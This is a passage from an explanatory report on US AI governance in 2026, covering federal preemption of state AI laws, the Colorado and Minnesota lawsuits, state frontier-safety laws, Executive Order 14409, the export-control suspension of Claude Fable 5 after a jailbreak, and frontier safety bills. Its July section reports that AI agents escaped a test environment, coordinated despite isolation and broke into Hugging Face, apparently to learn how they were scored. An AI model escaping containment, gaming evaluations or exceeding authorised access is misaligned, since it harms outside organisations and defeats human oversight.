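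He gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws. Pam Bondi did so on 9 January 2026, as Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026) reported. The attorney general chairs it, with members from the Justice Department's senior units, according to AI Law Wiki's *DOJ AI Litigation Task Force 2026* (2026). The order suggests two main grounds for a lawsuit, and lets the attorney general add any other:

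- The state law regulates interstate commerce in a way the Constitution forbids.
- Existing federal regulations already override it.

Neither ground looks strong against a typical state AI law. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers must house pigs whose pork is sold in the state, although nearly all the farms were elsewhere. A state law's effects on out-of-state companies are therefore not enough to defeat it. The argument from existing regulations also looks weak, because there were few federal AI regulations for a state law to conflict with. Trump himself had revoked the order behind the reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024.

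Trump gave the commerce secretary 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to identify "onerous" state AI laws. A state with a law on the list would become ineligible for BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, roughly what is left of its share after paying to build broadband networks. S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026) estimated that billions of dollars were at stake. Trump also told agencies to consider attaching similar conditions to their discretionary grants. A state that already had an offending law could qualify for those grants by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasted.

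The order's broadband penalty was close to the bargain the Senate had rejected five months earlier, but it had a weaker legal basis. Congress can attach conditions to money when it votes to spend it, but an agency that adds a condition later needs to find authority for it in the original law. The order reflects this limit by applying the penalty only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". A governor might still drop an AI bill rather than spend years in court over broadband money.

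Trump also told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees telephone, broadcasting and internet networks, to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The FCC's authority over communications networks probably doesn't extend to how companies report on their AI models. He told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make companies alter a model's "truthful outputs".

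Finally, Trump asked his advisers to draft a recommendation to Congress for a national law that would override state AI laws. The proposed law was not to override otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, state governments' own use of AI, or, in most cases, data centers. These exceptions applied only to the recommendation, so the task force could still sue over any kind of state AI law.

The White House published the recommendation on 20 March 2026, calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It asked Congress to stop states from regulating the development of AI but let them keep their general laws against harms such as fraud. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) called the recommendation "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems" the same day, Broadband Breakfast reported. The proposed ban on regulating development matters most for frontier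 safety, because a state with only general laws can act only after someone has been harmed.

### Colorado rewrites its law

Trump named one state law in his order, Colorado's AI Act of 2024. It covered "high-risk" systems, meaning AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a school place, medical care or a home, rather than frontier safety. Companies that built or used these systems would have had to guard against algorithmic discrimination, in which an AI's decisions disadvantage people because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. They would also have had to adopt risk-management measures, as Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026) explains.

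Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, signed the state's AI act in 2024 despite expressing "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). He spent the next two years asking legislators to revise it. In 2025 they failed to agree on changes and postponed the act's start to 30 June 2026.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on 9 April 2026. It argued that an AI model is a form of protected expression, as LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026) reports, so that rules about a model's outputs are rules about speech. On 24 April the Justice Department (2026) announced that it was joining the case. Proskauer (2026), a law firm, thought this was the government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since Trump's order.

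The Justice Department's announcement relied on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, which is not one of the two grounds the order suggests. The department argued that Colorado required companies to prevent even unintentional differences in outcomes between groups, while exempting systems designed to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". Barnes & Thornburg, another law firm, explains that the government saw the exemption as permission to treat people differently by race or sex without the justification the Constitution requires. This is a serious argument, and courts have become more receptive to such arguments. But it would not help much against a law that requires a company to report a dangerous model, because such a law doesn't sort people into groups.

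Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that a federal court issued a temporary order on 27 April blocking enforcement of Colorado's AI act. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* instead describes an agreement not to enforce the act against xAI until the court had ruled on a request for an injunction. The two accounts are compatible if the order put the agreement into effect. On either account, the court had not ruled on whether the act was constitutional when Polis signed its replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May.

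The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's suit delays it. It applies when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions about people, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Companies must give notice, keep records and provide for human review. They no longer have a general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) reported that legislators also dropped the bias audits and the diversity exemption that the Justice Department had attacked.

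The administration got most of what it wanted, but the task force can take only part of the credit, because the lawsuit probably hurried a change that was already coming. Polis had wanted a narrower law since before Trump returned to office, and CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* describes broad support for the new bill from both parties. Polis called the result "a model for the rest of the country", ColoradoBiz reported, while EPIC said it removed many important safety and testing requirements.

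### The FTC's proposed statement

On 1 July 2026, almost four months after Trump's deadline, the FTC (2026) asked for comments on a proposed policy statement. The statement used Colorado's law as its example of a state forcing companies to alter their models, although Colorado had repealed the law's duty to prevent discrimination seven weeks earlier. Both commissioners who voted approved it.

The FTC argues that AI companies tell customers, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give accurate answers. A company that secretly steers its model towards some other aim, such as an ideological one, therefore deceives its customers, which is illegal under the FTC Act. In the FTC's view, a state law requiring the steering doesn't excuse the company, and the law is itself "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

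The last step is weak because the FTC accepts that a company can avoid deceiving anyone by clearly disclosing what its model is designed to do. If so, a company can usually obey both the state and the FTC by adjusting its model and telling its customers about the change. Moriarty thinks the statement makes no meaningful case for preemption, and National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026) notes that the statement contains no formal preemption rule.

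Noah Kenney, an AI governance consultant who sent comments to the FTC, said its real effect was "signaling and pressure, not legal preemption", according to Westword's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026). He added that if federal officials decide which outputs count as neutral, companies can raise the same free-speech objection that xAI raised against Colorado.

### The Minnesota ruling

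The closest thing to a court test in 2026 was a case in Minnesota. The state banned "nudification", the use of AI to make realistic nude images of people from ordinary pictures, and set penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that the ban restricted free speech. The Justice Department filed in support of xAI (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

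The judge refused to block the law on 4 September. He found that xAI had waited about three months after the law passed to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* quotes him as finding "without hesitation" that the balance favoured the state. xAI appealed the same day.

This was a limited defeat for xAI and the Justice Department because the judge did not discuss whether the ban was constitutional. Another company that sued promptly might do better. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast still listed as an open question whether the task force or the FTC's theory would lead to a court ruling before Congress wrote a statute. A year after Trump signed his order, its central legal claims remained largely untested.

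### What the state frontier laws require

Most of this litigation concerned bias and sexual images. The laws on catastrophic risk are in California, New York and Illinois, and they mainly require developers to disclose information.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties on those earning over $500 million a year. These large developers must:

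- publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it, including a summary of their risk assessments
- send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. For example, developers must report a model that deceives them outside a test to escape their controls, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The law also protects employees who warn about catastrophic dangers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer, a small sum for a company with billions in revenue.

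California restored part of what Trump removed in January 2025, though companies send their confidential reports to a state office instead of the Commerce Department. It also went further than Biden in requiring companies to publish safety plans and in protecting whistleblowers. But companies don't need the state's permission to launch a model, and a company could comply with most of the law by writing a weak plan and following it.

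New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act a little over a week after Trump's order. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report any incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, a much shorter deadline than California's usual one. The act also sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

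The administration's arguments against Colorado do not fit these laws well, because the laws don't require developers to change a model's answers or equalise outcomes between groups. Two other parts of the December order are more relevant. Trump told the commerce secretary to look for laws that force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and he asked the FCC to consider its own disclosure standard. A free-speech challenge to compulsory safety reports is at least plausible, since courts sometimes strike down laws that make companies publish opinions they don't hold. A challenge to a duty to report facts about an incident to a state office would be harder to win.

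### One rulebook or fifty

The case for a single federal rulebook is stronger than its association with the ten-year moratorium suggests. A company trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so it will usually build to the strictest state's rules. Voters in Ohio are then affected by decisions made by California legislators they can't vote out. Federal agencies also know more than any state about foreign weapons programmes and cyberattacks, which helps them judge how dangerous a model is.

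State laws also impose real compliance costs, though these vary by law. California and New York already set different deadlines for reporting an incident. A company can satisfy both by meeting the shorter one, but if 20 states each defined an incident differently, staff could spend the first days of an emergency working out whom to tell. Trump's order stresses the burden on start-ups. That is a fair complaint about Colorado's original act, which covered ordinary businesses that used AI in hiring or lending, but not about California's heaviest duties.

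The argument about China also depends on what a law requires. Publishing a safety plan and reporting accidents take some staff time and hardly any computing power. A law that delayed a release for months could cause a company to lose its lead, but none of the California or New York provisions described above does that.

Opponents of preemption point out that if Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, the country would lose its only binding safety rules for frontier developers. The 2025 moratorium would have done this until 2035. States can also correct their mistakes quickly, as Colorado did when it rewrote its law before companies had to obey it. But the example also helps supporters of preemption, because it shows a state passing a law that its own governor thought was flawed.

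Some opponents of preemption now want federal safety rules as well as state ones. In September 2026, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked congressional leaders to leave state AI laws in place, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). They also asked Congress to require safety testing and incident reports, and to work with other countries to prevent "uncontrollable superintelligence". They wanted state officials to be able to enforce federal AI rules as well as state ones.

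The disagreement is therefore mostly about what Congress would put in place of the state laws, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors have had to revisit their preemption clause as a result. Some state action may survive whatever they decide. Florida, which has a Republican governor, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026, alleging that the company knowingly released an unsafe product. In September its attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails, as Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* reports. A claim about an unsafe product doesn't require an AI statute, so a federal law that overrode only state AI statutes could allow Florida's case to continue.

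## April to August 2026: a powerful hacking model, agent incidents and the first federal testing scheme

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company therefore released it only to selected partners, who would use it to fix flaws in important software before attackers found them. Eight weeks later Trump, who had spent more than a year removing safety rules, asked AI companies to let the government test their most powerful models before release.

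The best independent evidence on the model is *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models. One of the institute's tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimated that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22. No model had finished the test before, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16.

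The test conditions favoured the attacker. Testers had "explicitly directed" the model to attack and given it network access, according to the institute's comments in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The networks were small and undefended, and the model started with a foothold inside them, the AI Security Institute explained in a later update. The test is good evidence that a criminal or a foreign government could use such a model to take over a poorly protected network. It doesn't show whether the model could beat a bank's security team, or whether it would ever attack anyone without instructions.

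In the same update, the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* recounts the view of some sceptics that people should calm down about Mythos, because GPT-5.5 had similar scores on many hacking tests and its launch had not led to a catastrophe. That is a fair answer to the more excitable predictions, but the release of a model with similar scores also meant that Anthropic's caution could not keep the capability out of circulation for long, so a government worried about hacking would have to deal with the whole industry.

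On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street leaders to the Treasury to warn them about Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). The report relied on anonymous sources, but Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television (Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026)). Banks had particular reason to worry because they depend on complex, interconnected computer systems, many of them decades old.

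Bessent's position was awkward because one part of the administration was punishing Anthropic while another needed its help. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, as LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* explains. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic had sued. Bessent worked with Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, to bring Anthropic back into talks, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

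### A weaker order than the first draft

In May, the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft had agreed to submit models for security testing, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did. The details later disappeared from the department's website, as iTnews' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* reported. Meanwhile, the White House was drafting an executive order that would give the government up to 90 days to review an advanced model before release.

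Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May but called it off the same day. He disliked parts of it and thought it might weaken the United States against China. He did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead", according to *Trump signs scaled-back AI executive order setting 30-day voluntary safety review*. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had lobbied against the draft.

Reports differ on how strict the draft was. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the draft's testing as mandatory, while CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* describes the scheme as largely voluntary in both the draft and the signed order. Officials may have circulated more than one draft.

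Trump signed the final order on 2 June without a ceremony. It cut the 90 days to "up to 30", which Sacks called "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their releases. Sacks added that officials had agreed to apply the order only to models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, not to incremental versions.

The British results suggest a problem with this distinction, because officials who wait for a launch that looks like a big step could miss a large improvement between versions of the same model. The newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded twice as often on "The Last Ones" as the earlier one. Each version made only ten attempts, so some of that gain could be luck, but the newer version also completed a second simulated attack that no model had managed before.

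### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has fewer than 1,200 words. Much of it concerns defending government networks and critical infrastructure. For example, Trump told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could share information about software flaws and coordinate repairs. The testing scheme is in Section 3.

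Three departments run the scheme:

- the Treasury
- the Pentagon, through the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence
- the Department of Homeland Security, through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian networks

They had to consult the national cyber director, the White House science adviser and the Commerce Department, among others. The Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, therefore had no leading role. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, called it a significant choice to put an intelligence agency in charge of evaluating commercial AI.

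The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to write classified tests of hacking ability and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting other officials. Under Trump's order, a company has to ask whether its model is covered, whereas Biden's order used a published threshold of computing power that a company could check for itself.

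The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a company can ask whether a model it is developing is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early to strengthen their defences. Several news reports describe the government's access as coming before public release. In the text, it comes before the company gives the model to other trusted partners, which could be earlier. Because 30 days is a maximum, the access could also last only one day.

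Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This rules out licensing under the order but not all government intervention, a difference that mattered ten days later. Officials can't use Section 3 to block a release, but they can still use any power Congress has given them in other laws.

A company that stays out of the scheme faces no penalty under Trump's order. The order also sets no standard that a model must pass, gives the agencies no instructions for what to do if their tests find something alarming, and provides no new money. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, points out other gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, the agencies might define covered models too narrowly, or the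 review might be too short to find the risks.

Google's Kent Walker called the order "an important step forward". OpenAI went further and asked for binding federal rules and mandatory testing, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s going to be fine’*, published in September, reports that Trump directed officials in June to set up a framework for overseeing the release of the most advanced systems. This directive is almost certainly Executive Order 14409, since the dates and contents match. The order is easy to confuse with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued on 5 June, in which Trump told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier models faster and to make sure the systems they used were controllable. The Congressional Research Service treats the memorandum as a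 related but separate document.

The Los Angeles Times also reported that the details of the finished framework remained classified. Trump's order had called for only the benchmarks to be classified. Keeping those secret makes sense, because a detailed hacking test could help attackers and would let developers train their models to pass it. The case for secrecy is much weaker for the rules on how companies take part. Outsiders could not tell which models the scheme covered or whether any company had refused to join.

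### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released two versions of a new model: Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners, and Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and went to the public. Both were offline by the night of 12 June. Both sides agree that the government caused the suspension, but they disagree about whether it had good reason.

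The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took it to Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials. Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Sacks said that Dario Amodei refused and that the administration acted reluctantly, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

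Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then imposed export controls at Trump's direction. Anthropic now needed permission before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for everyone. A US official told Axios that Amodei called Lutnick that night to say the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

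Export controls were an odd tool because they exist to keep technology away from foreigners, and an American criminal could have exploited the same jailbreak. Officials probably used them because they took effect immediately and Section 3 offered no power to stop a release. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, report that their use raised questions about whether export law can regulate access to AI at all.

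Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the letter gave no specific details of the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later described the company's own tests. The jailbreak had led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including some from competitors, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line". Other security experts made a similar argument in an open letter.

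The public evidence favors Anthropic on the technical argument, although much of it comes from Anthropic. A US official said the government had run its own tests, which might have shown something worse. Officials also objected to the company's conduct, according to a source familiar with their thinking, who told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the jailbreak as isolated when it could have fixed the problem or paused access. Anthropic tells the public that its technology is dangerous in the wrong hands, so it should expect officials to be nervous when someone finds a hole in the safeguards. But a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the launch several times beforehand and had met no objection.

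Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where CAISI and the NSA rejected its first fixes as inadequate. It then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day. In return, Anthropic promised officials early access to future models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for government testing.

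At the government's request, OpenAI first released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the administration had approved. An administration official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration. Such a requirement is hard to reconcile with a voluntary scheme, and one person familiar with the events called it "a de-facto licensing regime".

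Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reported that both companies disliked case-by-case release decisions and wanted a fixed review process. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute with clear and fair procedures. Opponents of regulation have reason to agree about the procedures. Under a licensing law, a company at least knows what it must do and how to appeal, whereas Anthropic says it got a phone call and 90 minutes to take its models down.

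### The July break-ins and the employees' letter

Officials had worried in June about what people might do with a model. In July, OpenAI's AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped the environment meant to contain them during a test of their hacking ability. The agents then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

In August, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own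 agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during hacking tests that it had set up incorrectly, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency reported this in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

People who already worried about extinction saw these incidents as early examples of what they feared, because agents with a trivial aim had done serious harm that nobody had asked for. A sceptic could answer that the companies had told the agents to hack things and then contained them badly. This explains Anthropic's cases well but OpenAI's less well, because hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated in a way the company had tried to prevent, and it took about a week to notice.

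OpenAI and Anthropic could have fully followed the June order and still had the same accidents. The order provides for government access in the last weeks before a company shares a model with partners, but the break-ins happened during the companies' own tests.

Also in July, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to establish international safeguards that would let countries slow automated AI research together. Early counts put the number of signatories above 1,100, and the Los Angeles Times reported more than 1,300 by September. The companies had begun using their best models to train new ones, and the signatories feared where this could lead. They presumably wrote to the government because a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors.

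The letter matters mainly because of who signed it. The signatories work closely with the technology, and many would lose money if development slowed. The number of signatures doesn't show how many of their colleagues disagreed, and working at an AI company doesn't make someone a good forecaster. But after July it was harder to claim that only outsiders feared losing control of AI.

Congress turned its attention from the models to the companies' conduct. In early September, Josh Hawley opened a Senate investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. The Congressional Research Service had told members in July that they could keep the voluntary approach or require testing by law.

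### Who was worried, and about what

A senior industry source told the Los Angeles Times that "most of the administration is accelerationist", meaning that most officials want AI to advance as fast as possible. The source said Bessent and the Office of the National Cyber Director were the most concerned about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves faster than people can follow.

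This is one anonymous person's view, and it goes beyond the public record. Almost all of Bessent's known actions that spring and summer concerned hacking, though he may fear an intelligence explosion.

Officials who oppose regulation in general can still favour a forceful response to a particular national security threat, especially if they already distrust the company involved, so the split was also not simply between worried officials and accelerationists. Sacks fought a 90-day review as too burdensome, then defended an action that took a product away from all its users. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, publicly backed the suspension, writing that some things matter more than "pre-IPO valuation".

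The administration accepted the danger of hacking because testers could measure it, the possible victims included banks and the government itself, and agencies such as the NSA already had the job of preventing it. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that Mythos had "spooked the federal government" over cyberattacks and broader national security. After Mythos, officials showed interest in discussing limits on AI with China during Trump's visit to Beijing in May.

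The administration did not accept the danger of extinction from AI. The June order does not mention extinction or loss of control, and the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a measure for innovation and cybersecurity. The Congressional Research Service describes the change since Biden's order as an apparent shift from AI safety to AI security, meaning the protection of systems against threats such as cyberattacks.

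The two dangers overlap because an AI system that could break into other computers would be much harder to shut down. The NSA's tests measure hacking skill, so they could give some warning of a loss of control, even though Trump did not order them for that purpose. But the order calls for tests of what a model can do, and a model that attacks only on instruction can score the same as one that chooses its own targets, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

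## What the frontier AI safety bills would require

Under Trump's June order, a company can decline to let the government test its models. Most of the frontier AI bills in Congress would impose some mandatory duty on companies, but lawmakers disagree about what it should be.

Four of them are detailed enough to compare. The last column relies on the sponsors' own summary of their bill.

| | Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) |
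|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Sanders (I), Casar (D) |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over $100 million of computing, from firms earning $500 million | Superintelligence (ban) and "advanced" AI (pause) |
| Main duty | Take part in federal tests | Publish safety plans, report incidents, hire auditors | Keep the ability to shut the system down | Never build superintelligence, and pause advanced development |
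| Federal body in charge | Energy Department | Commerce Department | Department of Homeland Security | A new cabinet-level agency |
| Heaviest penalty | At least $1 million a day, with no maximum | $10 million a day per violation, or 10 years in prison | $20 million a day | "Corporate death penalty", or 20 years in prison |
| State law | No override | Closes three areas to the states | Overrides only open-records laws | Not mentioned |
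| Status, December 2026 | Not passed; sent to Senate Commerce | Not passed; sent to House Energy and Commerce, and Science | Not passed | Not passed |

### Hawley and Blumenthal: compulsory testing

Under the text published by the U.S. Congress, anyone developing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to join an Energy Department testing program and hand over the model's code, training data and weights on request. Developers that refuse would be banned from releasing the model, including by putting its weights online for anyone to download.

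The department's testers would try to break a model's safeguards at least as hard as a skilled attacker would. They would estimate how likely the model was to help a foreign enemy make weapons, threaten critical infrastructure, deceive its operators or escape their control. The department would give the company a formal report. It would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of the bill's passage and update it every year. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the department would also develop options, including "potential nationalization", in case superintelligence seems likely to arise. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

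The department could not block a release over a bad result, so a company that had taken part could launch its model immediately after an alarming report. The bill also doesn't define "participate". If a company has to wait for its results, a slow department could delay a launch for months, and if it only has to hand over the model, it could launch before the tests had finished.

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post, called the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to grow into active regulation. That is more or less the sponsors' stated aim, since they want the test results to guide permanent rules. The post also noted that the bill provides no new funding. This seems the more immediate problem, because the department would have 90 days to start testing the world's most capable models with its existing staff and money.

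### The FRONTIER Act's three versions

Obernolte and Trahan's proposal has gone through three versions, and press accounts sometimes mix them up.

They published the first, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, as a discussion draft on 4 June. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner, according to LawAI, the legal research group where Bullock works. The draft's three-year bar covered state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. DLA Piper concluded in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the bar could override the three state frontier laws. The draft also included parts of several other bipartisan bills, on subjects from fraud to the energy efficiency of data centers.

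Industry, civil society and labour groups all had objections, the Washington Examiner reported. ARI ran advertisements in Trahan's home state urging her to reject a ban on state AI laws, according to Roll Call. The White House had been sceptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

For the second version, the sponsors narrowed the proposal to frontier safety and introduced it as a bill on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Two Republicans, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin, and two Democrats, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam, joined them. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, though it dates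 the bill to June, when only the broader draft existed.

In November, Trahan was working on a third version, according to Lau and colleagues, who cite a Politico report. It would override only state laws weaker than the federal law. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

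### What developers would owe under the July bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the ones below it:

- Any developer of a model above 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model by the time it releases it. It must report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
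- A large developer must also register with the department, publish a safety framework and follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it has. It must report regularly, normally every three months, on the risks of the models it uses internally.
- A very large developer must also hire an "independent verification organization", licensed by the department, to judge whether its precautions are good enough.

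A company counts as large if, over the past three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. For the top tier, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The June draft had defined large developers using a revenue threshold of $500 million. Counting spending makes sense because a company can train a dangerous model long before it earns much from it. But a company must meet both thresholds, so a laboratory that spent billions and sold nothing would not be subject to the safety framework and the audits.

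The verification requirement is meant to stop a company from satisfying the law with a weak plan, as it could in California. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for every plan, and the largest companies would need an expert to report at least every six months on whether their plans worked. After each report, the company would have two weeks to explain how it was addressing any problems, and the expert would say whether that was enough.

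The standard is loose because it allows a company's precautions if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Someone who believed that a model would cure several diseases could approve a fairly high chance of disaster. Regulators in other fields also weigh risks against benefits, and a rule against any risk would forbid every frontier model. But two honest experts could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, because nobody can reliably estimate its benefits or its catastrophic risk.

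Each company would choose and pay its own verifier, as companies do with financial auditors. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless it had warned of the problem, but it would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. The largest companies would have a year to hire a verifier, starting when the department licensed the first one with room for clients. If no suitable organisation applied for a licence, the requirement would never take effect.

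### The emergency power

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". As in the June draft, the threshold is more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

- gives help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or similar weapon, or a cyber weapon, that is not publicly available
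- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
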